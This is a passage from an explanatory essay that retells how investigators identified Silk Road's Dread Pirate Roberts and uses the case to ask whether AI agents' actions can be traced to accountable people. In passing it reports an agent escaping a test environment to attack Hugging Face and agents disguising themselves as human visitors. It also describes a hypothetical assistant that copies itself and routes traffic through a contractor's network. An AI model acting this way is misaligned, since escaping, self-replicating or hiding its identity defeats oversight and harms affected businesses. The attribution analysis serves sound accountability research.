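# How the Silk Road pseudonym was traced to a person, and whether AI agents can be traced the same way

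## Silk Road, AI agents and what attribution means

Silk Road was an online marketplace, mostly for illegal drugs, that ran from 2011 until October 2013. Its users also traded in false identity documents and hacking software. *United States of America v. Ulbricht*, the federal appeals opinion by Lynch (2017), reports the government's estimate that thousands of vendors sold about $183 million worth of drugs there. The site took a commission on purchases. It had a private message system, a public forum, a support desk and a wiki of advice. The lead administrator went by Dread Pirate Roberts. Investigators knew that whoever used this name had created and managed the market, but not who that was. On October 1, 2013, federal agents arrested Ross Ulbricht in a San Francisco public library, and the government seized the servers and shut the site down. A jury convicted Ulbricht in February 2015.

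### What the tools hid

An anonymous market needs strangers to be able to reach each other, pay each other and trust a pseudonym without revealing their identities. Silk Road relied on Tor, Bitcoin and PGP for this.

Tor hides where people are. Ordinary internet traffic travels in packets that carry the addresses of both sender and receiver, so a customer's internet provider can build a complete profile of what the customer does online. Tor Project's *The privacy and anonymity protections Tor offers* explains that Tor encrypts traffic in layers and passes it through several relays. There are typically three, according to Tor Project's *A short introduction to Tor*, and each relay has the addresses of only its neighbours on the path. The internet provider sees a connection to Tor, and the website sees a connection from Tor. Silk Road ran as an "onion service", which also lets a website hide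 where its servers are. Tor does not stop people from revealing who they are in what they type. The Tor Project's browser manual says websites will not know who you are "unless you explicitly identify yourself", and much of the Silk Road story falls under that exception.

Payments went through Bitcoin, a digital currency that Lynch describes as "anonymous but traceable". Bitcoin accounts carry no names, but a shared ledger, the blockchain, records the transaction history of every coin, and anyone who runs the software can read it. If an investigator links an account to a person, they can also link that person to the account's whole transaction history.

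PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") is encryption software that uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Dread Pirate Roberts signed posts this way, so users could confirm that a post came from the holder of the key, and the public key never changed while the site existed. A signature doesn't reveal the signer's legal name, but it tied every signed post to a single key, which made the private key on Ulbricht's laptop damaging evidence at trial.

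Keys and names can both pass to someone else, though. Dread Pirate Roberts comes from *The Princess Bride*, William Goldman's 1973 novel and the 1987 film, in which each Roberts, once rich enough to retire, passes the name and its terrible reputation to a successor. Silk Road's administrator went by "Admin" until around January 2012, when a user called Variety Jones suggested the change. Prosecutors contended that the choice was deliberate, because the name supported a cover story in which the site's leadership had changed over time. Whatever the motive, a pseudonym, meaning a lasting name under which someone acts without giving a legal identity, can pass to a new user, so anyone who claims that the same person has used it throughout needs evidence.

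### Agents, operators and providers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts and websites. Agents differ from earlier generative AI in that they can act and directly affect the systems they connect to, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). For example, an agent can book a table at a restaurant that a chatbot would only suggest. This is already an ordinary use. Of the 30 prominent agents catalogued in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), seven have advertising that emphasizes tasks like filling in forms, ordering and booking.

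Suppose Dana works for a small firm that organises business dinners, and tells an agent to find a table for twelve on Friday. The agent books a table at each of nine restaurants and cancels none of the bookings. On Friday night eight restaurants have an empty table, and one of them wants to know who to bill.

The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and controls its accounts. Here that means Dana or Dana's firm, an ambiguity that will cause problems below. The provider is the company that supplies the AI model, or the computing service it runs on. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), which calls the provider the "vendor", describes the usual split between the two. The operator controls the agent's objectives, instructions and tools. The provider sees only the calls to its model, and logs each against an account. With some products the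 provider runs more of the system (OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent browses in a hosted virtual computer), but this example assumes that Dana's firm runs the agent on an office machine and pays for access to another company's model.

### The five links of attribution

Attribution means connecting an action to the software, account, organisation or person behind it. Clark and Landau, in *Proceedings of a Workshop on Deterring Cyberattacks*, observed that on the internet it can mean identifying a machine's owner, its location or the individual responsible for what it did. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates the machine, the person who pressed the keys and the party ultimately responsible, and argues that the right target depends on the purpose of the attribution. Identifying the machine may be enough for someone who only wants to stop an attack, but not for someone who wants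 to punish the attacker.

For AI agents it helps to cut the chain more finely. A full attribution connects:

1. the action to the agent, or other software, that performed it;
2. the agent to the account it ran on;
3. the account to a real person or organisation;
4. that person or organisation to responsibility for the action;
5. the records of all this to an investigator who can obtain them.

Any one of these can hold while the next one fails, as the restaurant is about to find out.

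A business that receives a reservation through its website may not even be able to tell that software made it. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents they studied disclose by default that they are AI. Six used browser labels resembling Chrome's and home or local internet addresses, so that their visits look like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. These figures come from public documents up to the end of 2025, not from tests of the agents, so some agents may disclose more than their makers wrote down. Signing has spread a little since then. Casper and colleagues describe a scheme from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare that lets websites verify requests from signed agents.

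Suppose the restaurant's booking carried a valid signature from a known agent product. The restaurant would know which product made the reservation, but that product may have millions of customers, and the signature doesn't show that Dana's firm was the one using it. The evidence that would show this is split between the restaurant and the product's provider. Chocron and colleagues point out that the affected business has the harmful actions and the network traffic, while the provider has detailed logs for each account but no efficient way to find the right session from an outsider's complaint. Their real example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, and OpenAI, whose agent had escaped a test environment, separately noticed anomalous activity in its own evaluation. Nobody had attributed the attack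 until the two investigations connected. They concede that ordinary investigation can close this gap in a single case, and that human attackers create the same gap, but their concern is that agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can work through them one at a time.

If Dana's firm had used the office machine to run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, there would be no provider's account to find, and no outside company would have a log of the model calls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people can use such models outside monitored environments, which makes misuse harder to trace.

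Even if the provider finds the account, that may not show who used it. Suppose the account is named "events-team" and three people at the firm share the password, which a thief may also have. Lin describes a similar problem in an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer. The traffic comes from a machine in Arkansas whose owner, Karen, had no part in the attack. An intruder named George is controlling the machine from Greece. Lin adds that even when an internet address leads to someone calling himself George, that doesn't show that George pressed the keys. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the term "thin identity" for the tie between an AI's action and a human principal, and compares it to the know-your-customer rules that require banks to verify who their clients are.

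Suppose the firm confirms that it was Dana. It is still unclear whether Dana owes the restaurant anything, because Dana asked for only one table, the firm pays for the account, the provider trained the model, and some other company may have written the agent software around it. Arbel and colleagues say explicitly that identifying the person in charge is a necessary first step, after which the law may or may not hold that person liable. In their more serious hypothetical case, set in 2030, a user taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door because the home network has been piggybacking on a defense contractor's. The FBI finds the householder easily, but no one can establish which AI did what, because some of the AI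 agents no longer exist and no one claims the one that authorised the routing. Even with better facts, the law may not settle who is liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in legal liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

The name on an agent can also belong to a real legal person who isn't the responsible party. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) warn about this "straw principal" in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*.

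Each connection depends on evidence that somebody kept and will hand over. In Lin's scenario, investigators take Karen's internet address to her internet provider with a subpoena. The company may have kept the relevant log only briefly, or may share one address among many customers. If the computer is abroad, the investigators may need help from foreign authorities, who can refuse. The restaurant, unlike the investigators, has no subpoena. The sum at stake is one evening's takings from one table, and the AI provider has good reason not to give a customer's details to any business that asks. The restaurant would therefore bear the loss even if existing logs contained every fact it needed.

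### Accidental traces, required records and accountability

If Dana's agent typed Dana's mobile number into the "special requests" box, the restaurant can call that number on Saturday morning. The number is an accidental trace, meaning evidence of identity that someone left by mistake. It links the action directly to a person, without going through the agent product or the provider's account. The old forum posts that gave investigators Ulbricht's name were also accidental traces.

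A required record is a record of identity or activity that a law, contract or standard obliges someone to keep. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which Casper and colleagues cite, requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events over their lifetime. For agents, the important kind of required record is the audit trail, a time-ordered record of which agent did what and under whose authority. Such a record depends on a rule that applies, a company that obeys it and somebody with the power to ask for the result, rather than on Dana being careless. Bitcoin's ledger doesn't fit well as either a required record or a product of carelessness, since no law obliged anyone to keep it, yet nobody could pay on Silk Road without adding to it.

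Accountability goes further than attribution because it requires the identified person or organisation to answer for the action and bear its consequences. He and colleagues argue that for agent actions with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract, only a reliable path to a definite legal person carries legal force. They accept that close observation, public reputations and preventive controls help, but a victim could observe an anonymous agent perfectly and still have no one to sue. Several of them have a stake in this conclusion because they work for bodies involved in running China's national identity system for agents. Their narrow claim still seems right, because a lawsuit needs a defendant. Without knowing the account holder's name, though, a provider that has found the right account can warn the holder, slow the agent down or suspend it. That would stop the next nine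 bookings even if nobody ever pays for the earlier ones.

In a 2009 email that Lynch quotes, Ulbricht described his plan for Silk Road as a storefront that "couldn't be traced back" to its owner, but investigators traced it to him. Are people who run AI agents likely to give themselves away as Ulbricht did, or will it take identity checks and audit trails to connect an agent's action to someone accountable for it? Would either approach work against an operator who has planned from the start not to be found?

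## How investigators found Ross Ulbricht's name

A tax investigator found Ulbricht's name with Google about four months before the arrest, but for three months could not persuade anyone who could act on it. Early press coverage drew on the criminal complaint, the sworn statement with which prosecutors open a federal case, and reporters took it as an account of the FBI's own detective work. Techdirt's *FBI's Case Against Silk Road Boss Is A Fascinating Read* described the forum post that contained Ulbricht's email address and added, "And, voila, the FBI had a name," though the FBI had not found the post itself.

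### The posts by "altoid"

Silk Road could be reached only through Tor, so it had to be advertised elsewhere. In January 2011, as the site was opening, a user called "altoid" posted about it on Shroomery, a forum about mushrooms, and on BitcoinTalk, a forum for Bitcoin users. Drugs-Forum rejected altoid's post as spam. In the BitcoinTalk post, dated January 29, altoid joined a discussion titled "A Heroin Store" and pretended to have no connection to the site, asking, "Has anyone seen Silk Road yet? It's kind of like an anonymous amazon.com." Altoid added that the site probably didn't have heroin but sold other things, and that a WordPress blog explained how to get there. These details come from a news report of the trial, *The incredibly simple story of how the gov't Googled Ross Ulbricht* (2015). The Shroomery post pointed to the same blog, according to a press summary of the complaint quoted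 in *Silk Road Author Arrested Due to Bad Operational Security* (Schneier, 2013).

Alone, the posts could show only that altoid knew about Silk Road when hardly anyone else did. That suggests an insider, though it would also fit a very early customer. The inference wasn't difficult. Ormsby (2013), in *How many pirates are there*, recalls finding the same posts while researching a book chapter on the site's beginnings and concluding that the owner was promoting it, but Ormsby missed the Gmail address.

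On October 11, 2011, altoid posted another message on BitcoinTalk, a job advertisement seeking "the best and brightest IT pro in the bitcoin community" to be lead developer at a venture-backed startup. It told applicants to write to rossulbricht@gmail.com. The advertisement was not incriminating by itself, but the same BitcoinTalk account had advertised Silk Road nine months earlier. This is a firmer connection than a username that appears on two different websites, since two strangers might choose the same name. It still left room for doubt, because anyone can type another person's email address into a post, and an enthusiastic early customer called Ross Ulbricht could have written both messages.

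By 2013 one of altoid's messages had disappeared from the forum, but its text survived because another user had quoted it in a reply. Forum software copies a quoted message into the reply, so deleting the original doesn't remove the copy.

Accounts differ over which message this was. The trial report identifies it as the January advertisement for Silk Road, which survived in a reply in the "Heroin Store" discussion. The New York Times' *The Tax Sleuth Who Took Down A Drug Lord* (2015), based largely on interviews with the investigator, identifies it as the message with the email address. The trial report is probably right, because it dates from the day of the testimony and gives both the date of the deleted post and the discussion that preserved it. If so, the reply preserved the clue that led to altoid, and the email address was in a different post.

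### Gary Alford's search

The investigator was Gary Alford, a special agent of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. In February 2013 his supervisors assigned him to a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) task force in Manhattan that had made little progress on Silk Road. He began by investigating small-time vendors who sold Bitcoin on the site. In spare moments he read about Silk Road's origins and about Dread Pirate Roberts, whose political writing filled the message boards.

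He reasoned that because the market ran only on Tor, somebody must have mentioned it on the ordinary internet for new customers to hear about it. At trial he testified that he had searched Google for "Silk Road" together with ".onion", the ending of Tor site addresses, and had looked only at pages from before January 31, 2011. The date limit mattered most because Silk Road was famous by 2013, and an unrestricted search would have brought up a great many pages by journalists and customers. Ending the search at the market's opening left the few people who had mentioned it before it was widely known.

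The Times dates the search to the last weekend of May 2013. Over the following weekend Alford read everything altoid had written, found the Gmail address, and searched for the name in it. He found a young man from Texas who admired the economist Ludwig von Mises and the politician Ron Paul, as Dread Pirate Roberts did. This shared admiration is weak evidence against Ulbricht, because thousands of other libertarians would have matched equally well. When the complaint used the same interest in Mises, Techdirt objected that lots of people follow the Mises Institute.

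By early June, an investigator using a search engine had found Ross Ulbricht's name, which the better-known agencies did not have. A Homeland Security agent who had worked on the case since mid-2011 first heard it in September 2013.

### Why the lead lay unused until September

Alford had a lead that pointed to Ulbricht but did not prove the case against him. He took it to his supervisors on a Monday in June and got no reaction. At first he assumed that other agents had already looked at Ulbricht and ruled him out. He kept collecting material, and entered Ulbricht's name in the DEA's database of potential suspects beside the aliases altoid and Dread Pirate Roberts. He asked for surveillance and subpoenas but didn't get what he wanted. Serrin Turner, the Manhattan prosecutor in charge, was coordinating several agencies and, by Alford's account, gave his findings little weight. Later in the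 summer Alford visited the main FBI team and mentioned a suspect in San Francisco. Nobody followed up, and a fellow IRS agent told him to forget it.

The Times attributes much of this to Alford's status. He had joined late, lacked the FBI agents' technical background, and came from a task force that hadn't produced much. "No one was taking them seriously," said an agent who was at the FBI meeting and wished they had asked more. The account comes mainly from Alford, who had reason to feel slighted, but several people with knowledge of the investigation confirmed its outline, and the agent's regret also supports it.

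The sceptics had some reason for doubt. In June the case against Ulbricht consisted of a forum account, an email address and an interest in Austrian economics, and putting everyone with a similar profile under surveillance would have meant watching a lot of innocent people. The failure to compare his name with the FBI team's files is harder to defend, because the team had no serious candidate of its own and the check would have taken an afternoon at most.

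### What the other investigators had

Comparing those files would have been worthwhile. While Alford was trying to persuade others to take Ulbricht seriously as a suspect, other people had several more traces of him but didn't recognize their significance.

One clue was a question on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. In early March 2012 someone opened an account there under the name Ross Ulbricht, using Ulbricht's Gmail address. At 8:39 on the morning of March 16 the account holder asked, "How can I connect to a Tor hidden service using curl in php?" (PHP is a programming language for websites, and curl is a tool for fetching data from other machines.) Less than a minute later the account holder changed the username to "frosty", and several weeks after that changed the email address to frosty@frosty.com. Stack Overflow still had the original name, and the FBI got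 it with a subpoena, according to The Register (2013).

Techdirt reasonably objected that the complaint treated the change of name as suspicious in itself, when people with nothing to hide also use pseudonyms and false email addresses. The question wasn't incriminating by itself either, since there are lawful reasons to write software for Tor. It became significant because of evidence that the FBI took from Silk Road's main server. Police in Iceland copied the server on July 23, 2013, and the FBI had the copy by about July 29. It contained a PHP script that used curl. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, the script contained code identical to code in the Stack Overflow discussion, but Techdirt describes the code on Silk Road as a modified version. Even an exact match would not prove that Ulbricht ran Silk Road, because Stack Overflow is public and whoever ran the site could have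 copied the code from it. The name "frosty" was harder to explain away, because the FBI had learned that the computer from which Dread Pirate Roberts logged in to Silk Road was also called Frosty.

The FBI also had a location for Dread Pirate Roberts, who reached the site through a virtual private network (VPN), an intermediate server that passes traffic on and hides where it came from. In June 2013 someone used a café's internet connection to log in to a server that controlled Silk Road. Krebs on Security (2013), a news site on computer crime, reported from the complaint that the café was 500 feet from the San Francisco hotel where Ulbricht was staying. The Times reported that it was a few hundred feet from his home address. Either way, plenty of other people in a dense city live or stay that close to a café, so the login only narrowed the search to a neighbourhood. Krebs on Security quoted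 the security researcher Nicholas Weaver, who was amazed that the site had lasted so long when its owner wasn't even using Tor to administer it.

In July 2013 US border officers intercepted a package from Canada addressed to Ulbricht's apartment in San Francisco. It contained nine forged identity documents, each in a different name, according to PBS NewsHour's *The Web's biggest illegal drug marketplace is shut down by the FBI* (2013). One was a California driving licence with Ulbricht's photograph and true date of birth, Krebs on Security reported. Homeland Security agents went to the address in the middle of the month and recognised Ulbricht from the cards. He mostly refused to answer questions, but although the agents hadn't mentioned Silk Road, he volunteered that "hypothetically" anyone could go to a website of that name and buy drugs or false papers. The agents wrote up the visit without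 knowing that he was a suspect in a much larger case.

Renting servers under false names is a plausible use for the fake ID cards. *Declaration of Christopher Tarbell* (Tarbell, 2014), the sworn account of the FBI's lead agent on the case, describes Ulbricht leasing several servers from a web-hosting company, at least one of them anonymously, but doesn't connect the cards to the rentals. The package was poor evidence of who ran Silk Road because, as its recipient had pointed out, anybody could buy fake IDs on the site.

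The cards also show that Ulbricht was inconsistent about operational security, the practice of keeping a hidden activity separate from one's known identity. His housemates knew him as "Josh", but he had documents with his own photo mailed to his home.

In August 2013, then, the evidence lay like this:

| Evidence | Date | Who had it | What it could show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altoid's posts about Silk Road | January 2011 | Alford; anyone who searched | Altoid knew of the market as it opened |
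| Altoid's job notice with the Gmail address | October 2011 | Alford; anyone who searched | Altoid was probably Ross Ulbricht |
| Question about Tor, asked as Ross Ulbricht and then as "frosty" | March 2012 | Public under "frosty"; Stack Overflow had the original name | Ulbricht was writing software for a Tor site |
| Login from a San Francisco café | June 2013 | FBI | The administrator had been in that neighbourhood |
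| Copy of the server, with the matching code | July 2013 | FBI | How the site worked, and what its users did and wrote |
| Nine false identity documents | July 2013 | Homeland Security | Ulbricht had probably ordered false papers |

Nobody on the investigation had put the rows together.

### The September telephone call

In early September Alford reviewed his findings again and asked a colleague to run another background check on Ulbricht. This time the database returned the July report on the identity cards, including the remark about Silk Road. Alford called Turner, who typed Ulbricht's address into a computer, saw how close it was to the café, and swore loudly.

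Turner set up a conference call for the same day with Alford, Christopher Tarbell of the FBI and Jared Der-Yeghiayan of Homeland Security. Alford described the questions Ulbricht had asked on programmers' message boards under the screen name Frosty. Tarbell interrupted to explain what the FBI's Frosty was. "That's the guy," Tarbell said, according to two people who spoke to the Times.

It isn't clear how Alford knew about the username "frosty", and the Times doesn't explain it. According to The Register, it took an FBI subpoena to reveal that the username had once been Ross Ulbricht, and Alford had struggled to get subpoenas.

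The match was persuasive because Alford and the FBI had reached the same unusual word from different starting points. Alford had worked from a forum post towards a person, and the FBI had worked from the site's infrastructure towards a computer. Many people live near a café or read Mises, but very few of them would also have used the name of Dread Pirate Roberts's computer while asking how to connect to a hidden site on Tor.

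In mid-September the FBI obtained court orders for the surveillance Alford had wanted. The orders allowed agents to collect routing data from Ulbricht's internet connection, showing which addresses his devices contacted and when, but not the content of any messages. Within days agents had established that Dread Pirate Roberts was logging in moments after Ulbricht went online. Turner and Tarbell then drafted the complaint. It refers to Alford only as "Agent 1" and omits the three months of indifference he met, which largely explains why so many readers credited the FBI with his search.

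### How the FBI found the server

The conference call depended on what the FBI had learned about Silk Road's servers. How the FBI located the main one, which Tor should have hidden, is still disputed. Tarbell gave the government's explanation under oath in September 2014, nearly a year after the arrest.

In early June 2013, Tarbell wrote, he and a colleague typed various entries into the username, password and CAPTCHA boxes on Silk Road's public login page. (A CAPTCHA is an image of distorted letters that visitors copy out to prove they are human.) When they examined the data packets that came back, they found that some headers listed a source internet address that didn't belong to any known Tor relay. Tarbell typed this address into an ordinary browser, and the CAPTCHA from Silk Road's login page appeared. He concluded that the page's code was misconfigured and was leaking the server's true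 address. Public records placed the address at a data centre in Iceland. On June 12 the US government asked the Icelandic authorities for help. The Reykjavik police found heavy Tor traffic on the server, then obtained a court order under Icelandic law and secretly copied the server's contents.

Ulbricht's defence didn't believe the FBI's account of how it found the server. In a sworn statement, *Declaration of Josh Horowitz* (2014), Horowitz, a defence lawyer with technical training, called the account implausible given the server's configuration files. He also argued that it differed in important respects from the June 12 letter to Iceland, which suggested that the FBI might have found the server in another way. In an independent technical critique, *Analyzing the FBI’s Explanation of How They Located Silk Road*, Cubrilovic concludes that the explanation doesn't match how Tor's hidden services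 work.

The difficulty follows from Tor's design, in which each relay has only its neighbours' addresses. A packet that reaches a visitor over Tor should therefore carry the address of the relay nearest the visitor, however badly the website is written. A careless site can reveal its own address in the text of a page, such as an error message, but Tarbell wrote that the address was in the packet headers. It could get there only if the FBI's computer was exchanging data with the server outside Tor. The declaration doesn't identify the coding mistake that would have caused this.

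Some evidence supports Tarbell's account. After the arrest, investigators found a log on Ulbricht's computer with several entries about leaked IP addresses. In March 2013 he recorded an attack on the server and concluded that "someone knew the real IP". On May 3 he recorded a leak and a move to a new machine, and on May 26 he wrote that he had exposed the forum's address twice. Another leak in early June would fit this pattern, but the log can't confirm that the June leak happened the way Tarbell described.

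By February 2013, the FBI had a lead on a different server in the same Icelandic data centre and had asked Iceland for help with it. Tarbell wrote that the FBI received the data from that server in May, that he took it to be a private entry point to Tor used by Silk Road's administrator, and that it did not lead to the main server. Readers who find the login-page story technically odd may wonder whether this earlier server did lead the FBI to the main one.

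Ulbricht's lawyers asked the court to exclude virtually all the evidence, arguing that if the FBI had found the server illegally, everything that followed from it was tainted. The trial judge refused on October 10, 2014, without finding that Tarbell was right (Forrest, 2014, *Opinion & Order*). The US constitutional protection against unreasonable searches belongs to people rather than things, so a defendant challenging a search must show a personal privacy interest in what the police searched. Ulbricht had never stated that the Icelandic server was his, and he declined to do so when the judge gave him a last chance three days before the ruling.

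Claiming the server would have connected Ulbricht with Silk Road, which the prosecution had to prove. Forrest acknowledged that this might look like a catch-22, but pointed out that prosecutors couldn't have used such a statement as evidence of guilt. They could have used it only to challenge him if he testified and contradicted it. Without the statement, the FBI's methods, "lawful or unlawful", were beyond the court's purview. Forrest also saw no basis for a hearing, so the motion ended without Tarbell having to defend the explanation under questioning.

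### Whether the Google search was decisive

If the FBI's account of the server is doubtful, the story about Google may be too. The suspicion is of parallel construction, in which investigators learn something from a source they want to keep secret, such as an intelligence agency, and then build a second, presentable trail to the same fact. Within an hour of Schneier's post, a reader suggested in the comments that the National Security Agency had identified Ulbricht first and that investigators had found the forum posts afterwards. Another, more cautious commenter wrote that the public didn't know the order of events, and that an old forum post looks like an obvious clue only to someone who already has the answer. Techdirt passed on a related theory about the identity cards, that the FBI had identified Ulbricht by hacking and then tipped off the border officers to check his mail.

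The July visit is evidence against the theory about the cards. Krebs on Security reported Weaver's argument that investigators would not have sent agents to question Ulbricht about fake IDs if they knew he was Dread Pirate Roberts, because the visit might have prompted him to flee. The visit makes sense if the agents thought he was an ordinary buyer.

The doubts about the Google search are weaker still. Ormsby had found altoid's posts without any agency's help and drawn the same conclusion about who wrote them, so an outsider could follow the trail. The months of neglect would also be odd in a cover story. An agency inventing a respectable origin for secret knowledge would want its investigator to be believed and would have little reason to leave his search unpublicized, yet Alford's colleagues ignored him until September. This doesn't rule out a hidden source on the server side, where the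 government's explanation has real technical problems, but Alford's search didn't depend on the server.

Alford's search may not have been decisive. It supplied Ross Ulbricht's name, but the name wasn't credible until the café, the cards and Frosty also pointed to him. The FBI might have identified Ulbricht without Alford. It had Silk Road's code from the end of July, and a web search for a distinctive line of that code could have led to the question on Stack Overflow. A subpoena to Stack Overflow could then have led to Ulbricht. But when Alford visited the FBI team later that summer, they had never heard of Ulbricht.

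## How the name was proved in court

Jared Der-Yeghiayan of Homeland Security was investigating Mark Karpeles, the owner of Mt. Gox, a large Bitcoin exchange in Japan, when Gary Alford's lead reached him on about September 10, 2013. A few weeks earlier, he had obtained a warrant to search Karpeles's email accounts. He had also written pages of notes on how closely Dread Pirate Roberts's prose resembled that of Anand Athavale, a Canadian. Investigators eventually dropped both men, although on paper the case against either was about as strong as the case against Ulbricht had been in June.

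### The wrong suspects

The suspicion of Karpeles began with silkroadmarket.org, a page on the ordinary internet that told visitors how to reach the market through Tor. From February 2011 to February 2012, the page sat on a server that Karpeles controlled. One of his websites also used the same wiki software as Silk Road. He had a possible motive, because Silk Road created demand for bitcoins and so brought customers to Mt. Gox. Prosecutors set out this reasoning in a letter to the trial judge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ross William Ulbricht* (2015), to explain why the suspicion had come to nothing.

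The emails showed that Karpeles also ran a web-hosting business, which rented server space to many customers and accepted bitcoins. One of those customers owned silkroadmarket.org and had asked the support desk in March 2011 how to add memory. The customer had registered the site under the name "Richard Page", at a California address that Der-Yeghiayan could not connect to anyone. According to his testimony in the trial transcript, *United States of America v. Ross William Ulbricht* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2015), he found the same name, address and telephone number on Ulbricht's laptop after the arrest. Without the laptop, nobody could have known that the best evidence against Karpeles actually pointed to Ulbricht.

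The other points were weak without the server. Any owner of a Bitcoin exchange had the same motive, and anyone could download the wiki software for free. Ulbricht's lawyer, Joshua Dratel, got Der-Yeghiayan to agree that Karpeles and Silk Road had both used an outdated version of the software. That makes a coincidence somewhat less likely, but it doesn't link Karpeles to Silk Road's own servers.

Karpeles had also offered, through a lawyer, to give the authorities information about Silk Road in exchange for immunity. According to the prosecutors' letter, he wanted immunity from a charge of running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and his information concerned a suspicious Mt. Gox account. The account holder had passed the exchange's identity check with a California identity card, but the name on the card differed from the one in the account's email address. After Ulbricht's arrest,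 investigators tied this account to him too, through the internet addresses that had accessed it and transaction records in his Gmail.

Der-Yeghiayan's evidence against Athavale was a comparison of Dread Pirate Roberts's writing with posts by "Liberty Student", a user of the Mises Institute's forum whom he believed to be Athavale. He listed more than twenty similarities. Both wrote "alot" as one word, "lemme" for "let me" and "rout" for "route". Both sometimes ended sentences with "amigo", and both discussed agorism, a form of libertarianism that favours black markets. He sent the posts to an English professor for analysis. Serrin Turner, the lead prosecutor, told the judge that the comparison was "actually quite silly" when you looked at it closely.

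At least one other investigator had Athavale's name. In April 2013 a Silk Road user called DeathFromAbove claimed to know that Dread Pirate Roberts was Athavale, and demanded $250,000 from him to keep quiet. The blackmailer was Carl Force, a DEA agent working on the case from Baltimore, who was using an account his superiors knew nothing about. There is no evidence that Dread Pirate Roberts paid, and a journal entry on Ulbricht's laptop dismissed the threat as "bogus". Lynch reasons that Athavale would probably have reacted more strongly if he had been Dread Pirate Roberts. That seems right, since he would have had little reason to bluff in his own journal.

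### What a lead is worth

A likelihood ratio gives a rough measure of how far a piece of evidence should move an investigator. It is the probability of finding the evidence if the suspect is the right person, divided by the probability of finding it if he isn't. To update the odds, multiply them by the ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if right person) ÷ P(evidence if wrong person)

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody on the case calculated them. If about a million people could have been running Silk Road, the odds that any one of them was running it start at about one to a million.

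| Illustrative evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that Ulbricht is Dread Pirate Roberts |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Altoid's posts and the Gmail address | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Living near the café | 8 | 1 to 125 |
| The username "frosty" | 500 | 4 to 1 |
| Evidence from the arrest | 10,000 | 40,000 to 1 |

In this example, Alford's discovery is a thousand times more likely if Ulbricht is guilty than if he is innocent, but Ulbricht is still probably innocent because the search began with so many candidates. After the September telephone call, the odds of guilt are 4 to 1, or 80%. That is more than enough to put someone under surveillance, but a court that convicted at those odds would be wrong about one defendant in five. One more piece of evidence that is 10,000 times more likely if he is guilty cuts the chance of error to about one in 40,000.

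Multiplying works only if each ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. If twenty similarities from the Athavale list are each given a modest ratio of 2 without that adjustment, their product is slightly more than a million. That raises odds of one to a million to about even, although the main evidence against Athavale is that he misspells "a lot".

Two items on the list overlap. Liberty Student and Dread Pirate Roberts both discussed agorism, and both mentioned Samuel Konkin, the writer who founded it, but people who discuss agorism tend to mention its founder. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred discusses agorism, one in a hundred mentions Konkin, and nine in ten of those who discuss agorism also mention him. The agorism match then multiplies the odds by 100, and the Konkin match multiplies them by only about 1.1 more, for a combined ratio of about 111. Treating the two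 matches as independent would give 100 times 100, or 10,000, which overstates the evidence ninetyfold.

The spelling mistakes have less to do with politics, but Der-Yeghiayan was looking for matches across thousands of posts, and anyone who does that will find some.

### The arrest

Each stage of the case required a different amount of evidence. To get a court order to collect routing data from Ulbricht's internet connection, prosecutors only had to certify that the data was likely to be relevant to an investigation. They obtained five of these orders in September 2013, covering his home router and the devices that regularly connected to it. A search warrant requires probable cause, a standard that the mistaken case against Karpeles had also met. To convict, a jury must be convinced of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

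Ulbricht argued on appeal that collecting the routing data should have required a warrant. Lynch disagreed, because internet users give this information to their provider just as telephone users give theirs the numbers they dial. Part of the opinion may no longer stand. Go Syfert's *United States v. Ulbricht, 858 F.3d 71 (2d Cir. 2017)* lists a 2025 appeals decision that cites the opinion as abrogated on some grounds by *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court's 2018 decision on mobile-phone location records.

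Tor hid which sites Ulbricht visited, so the routing data could show when he was online but not that he was using Silk Road. Investigators needed to compare those times with when Dread Pirate Roberts was online, which Der-Yeghiayan could see from inside the site. In July 2013 he had taken over the account of "Cirrus", a member of the site's support staff, who cooperated. As Cirrus, he was paid about $1,000 a week in bitcoin to help run the market, Vice reported from the trial. The account also gave him access to the private chat that Dread Pirate Roberts used with employees.

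Matching times were suggestive, but many people in San Francisco go online in the evening, so the agents wanted to catch Ulbricht while he was logged in as Dread Pirate Roberts. On October 1 they watched him walk into a public library, and a few minutes later Dread Pirate Roberts appeared in the staff chat. Der-Yeghiayan, writing as Cirrus, asked him to look at a message that users had flagged on the site, so that he would log in to the marketplace as well as the chat. Once he had, Der-Yeghiayan signalled to the other agents, who arrested Ulbricht and seized the laptop.

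The screen showed the conversation with Cirrus and the flagged message, which was spam about Atlantis, a competing market. Dread Pirate Roberts never answered Cirrus again. When Der-Yeghiayan clicked back in the browser, he found an administrative page with "mastermind" in its address, according to Courthouse News. He had worked on the site for months without learning that this page existed, and only Dread Pirate Roberts could open it.

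This is much better evidence than a forum post, because agents had sent the pseudonym a request and then found the man in front of them carrying it out. But it covered only one afternoon. Dratel asked Der-Yeghiayan whether he could testify about who had been behind the screen in any of his other conversations with Dread Pirate Roberts. "No, I cannot," he replied. Dratel also pointed out that everybody on Silk Road had taken Der-Yeghiayan for somebody else. This was a good point, because the prosecution's own witness had shown how an account could change hands without the boss noticing.

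### The laptop and the house

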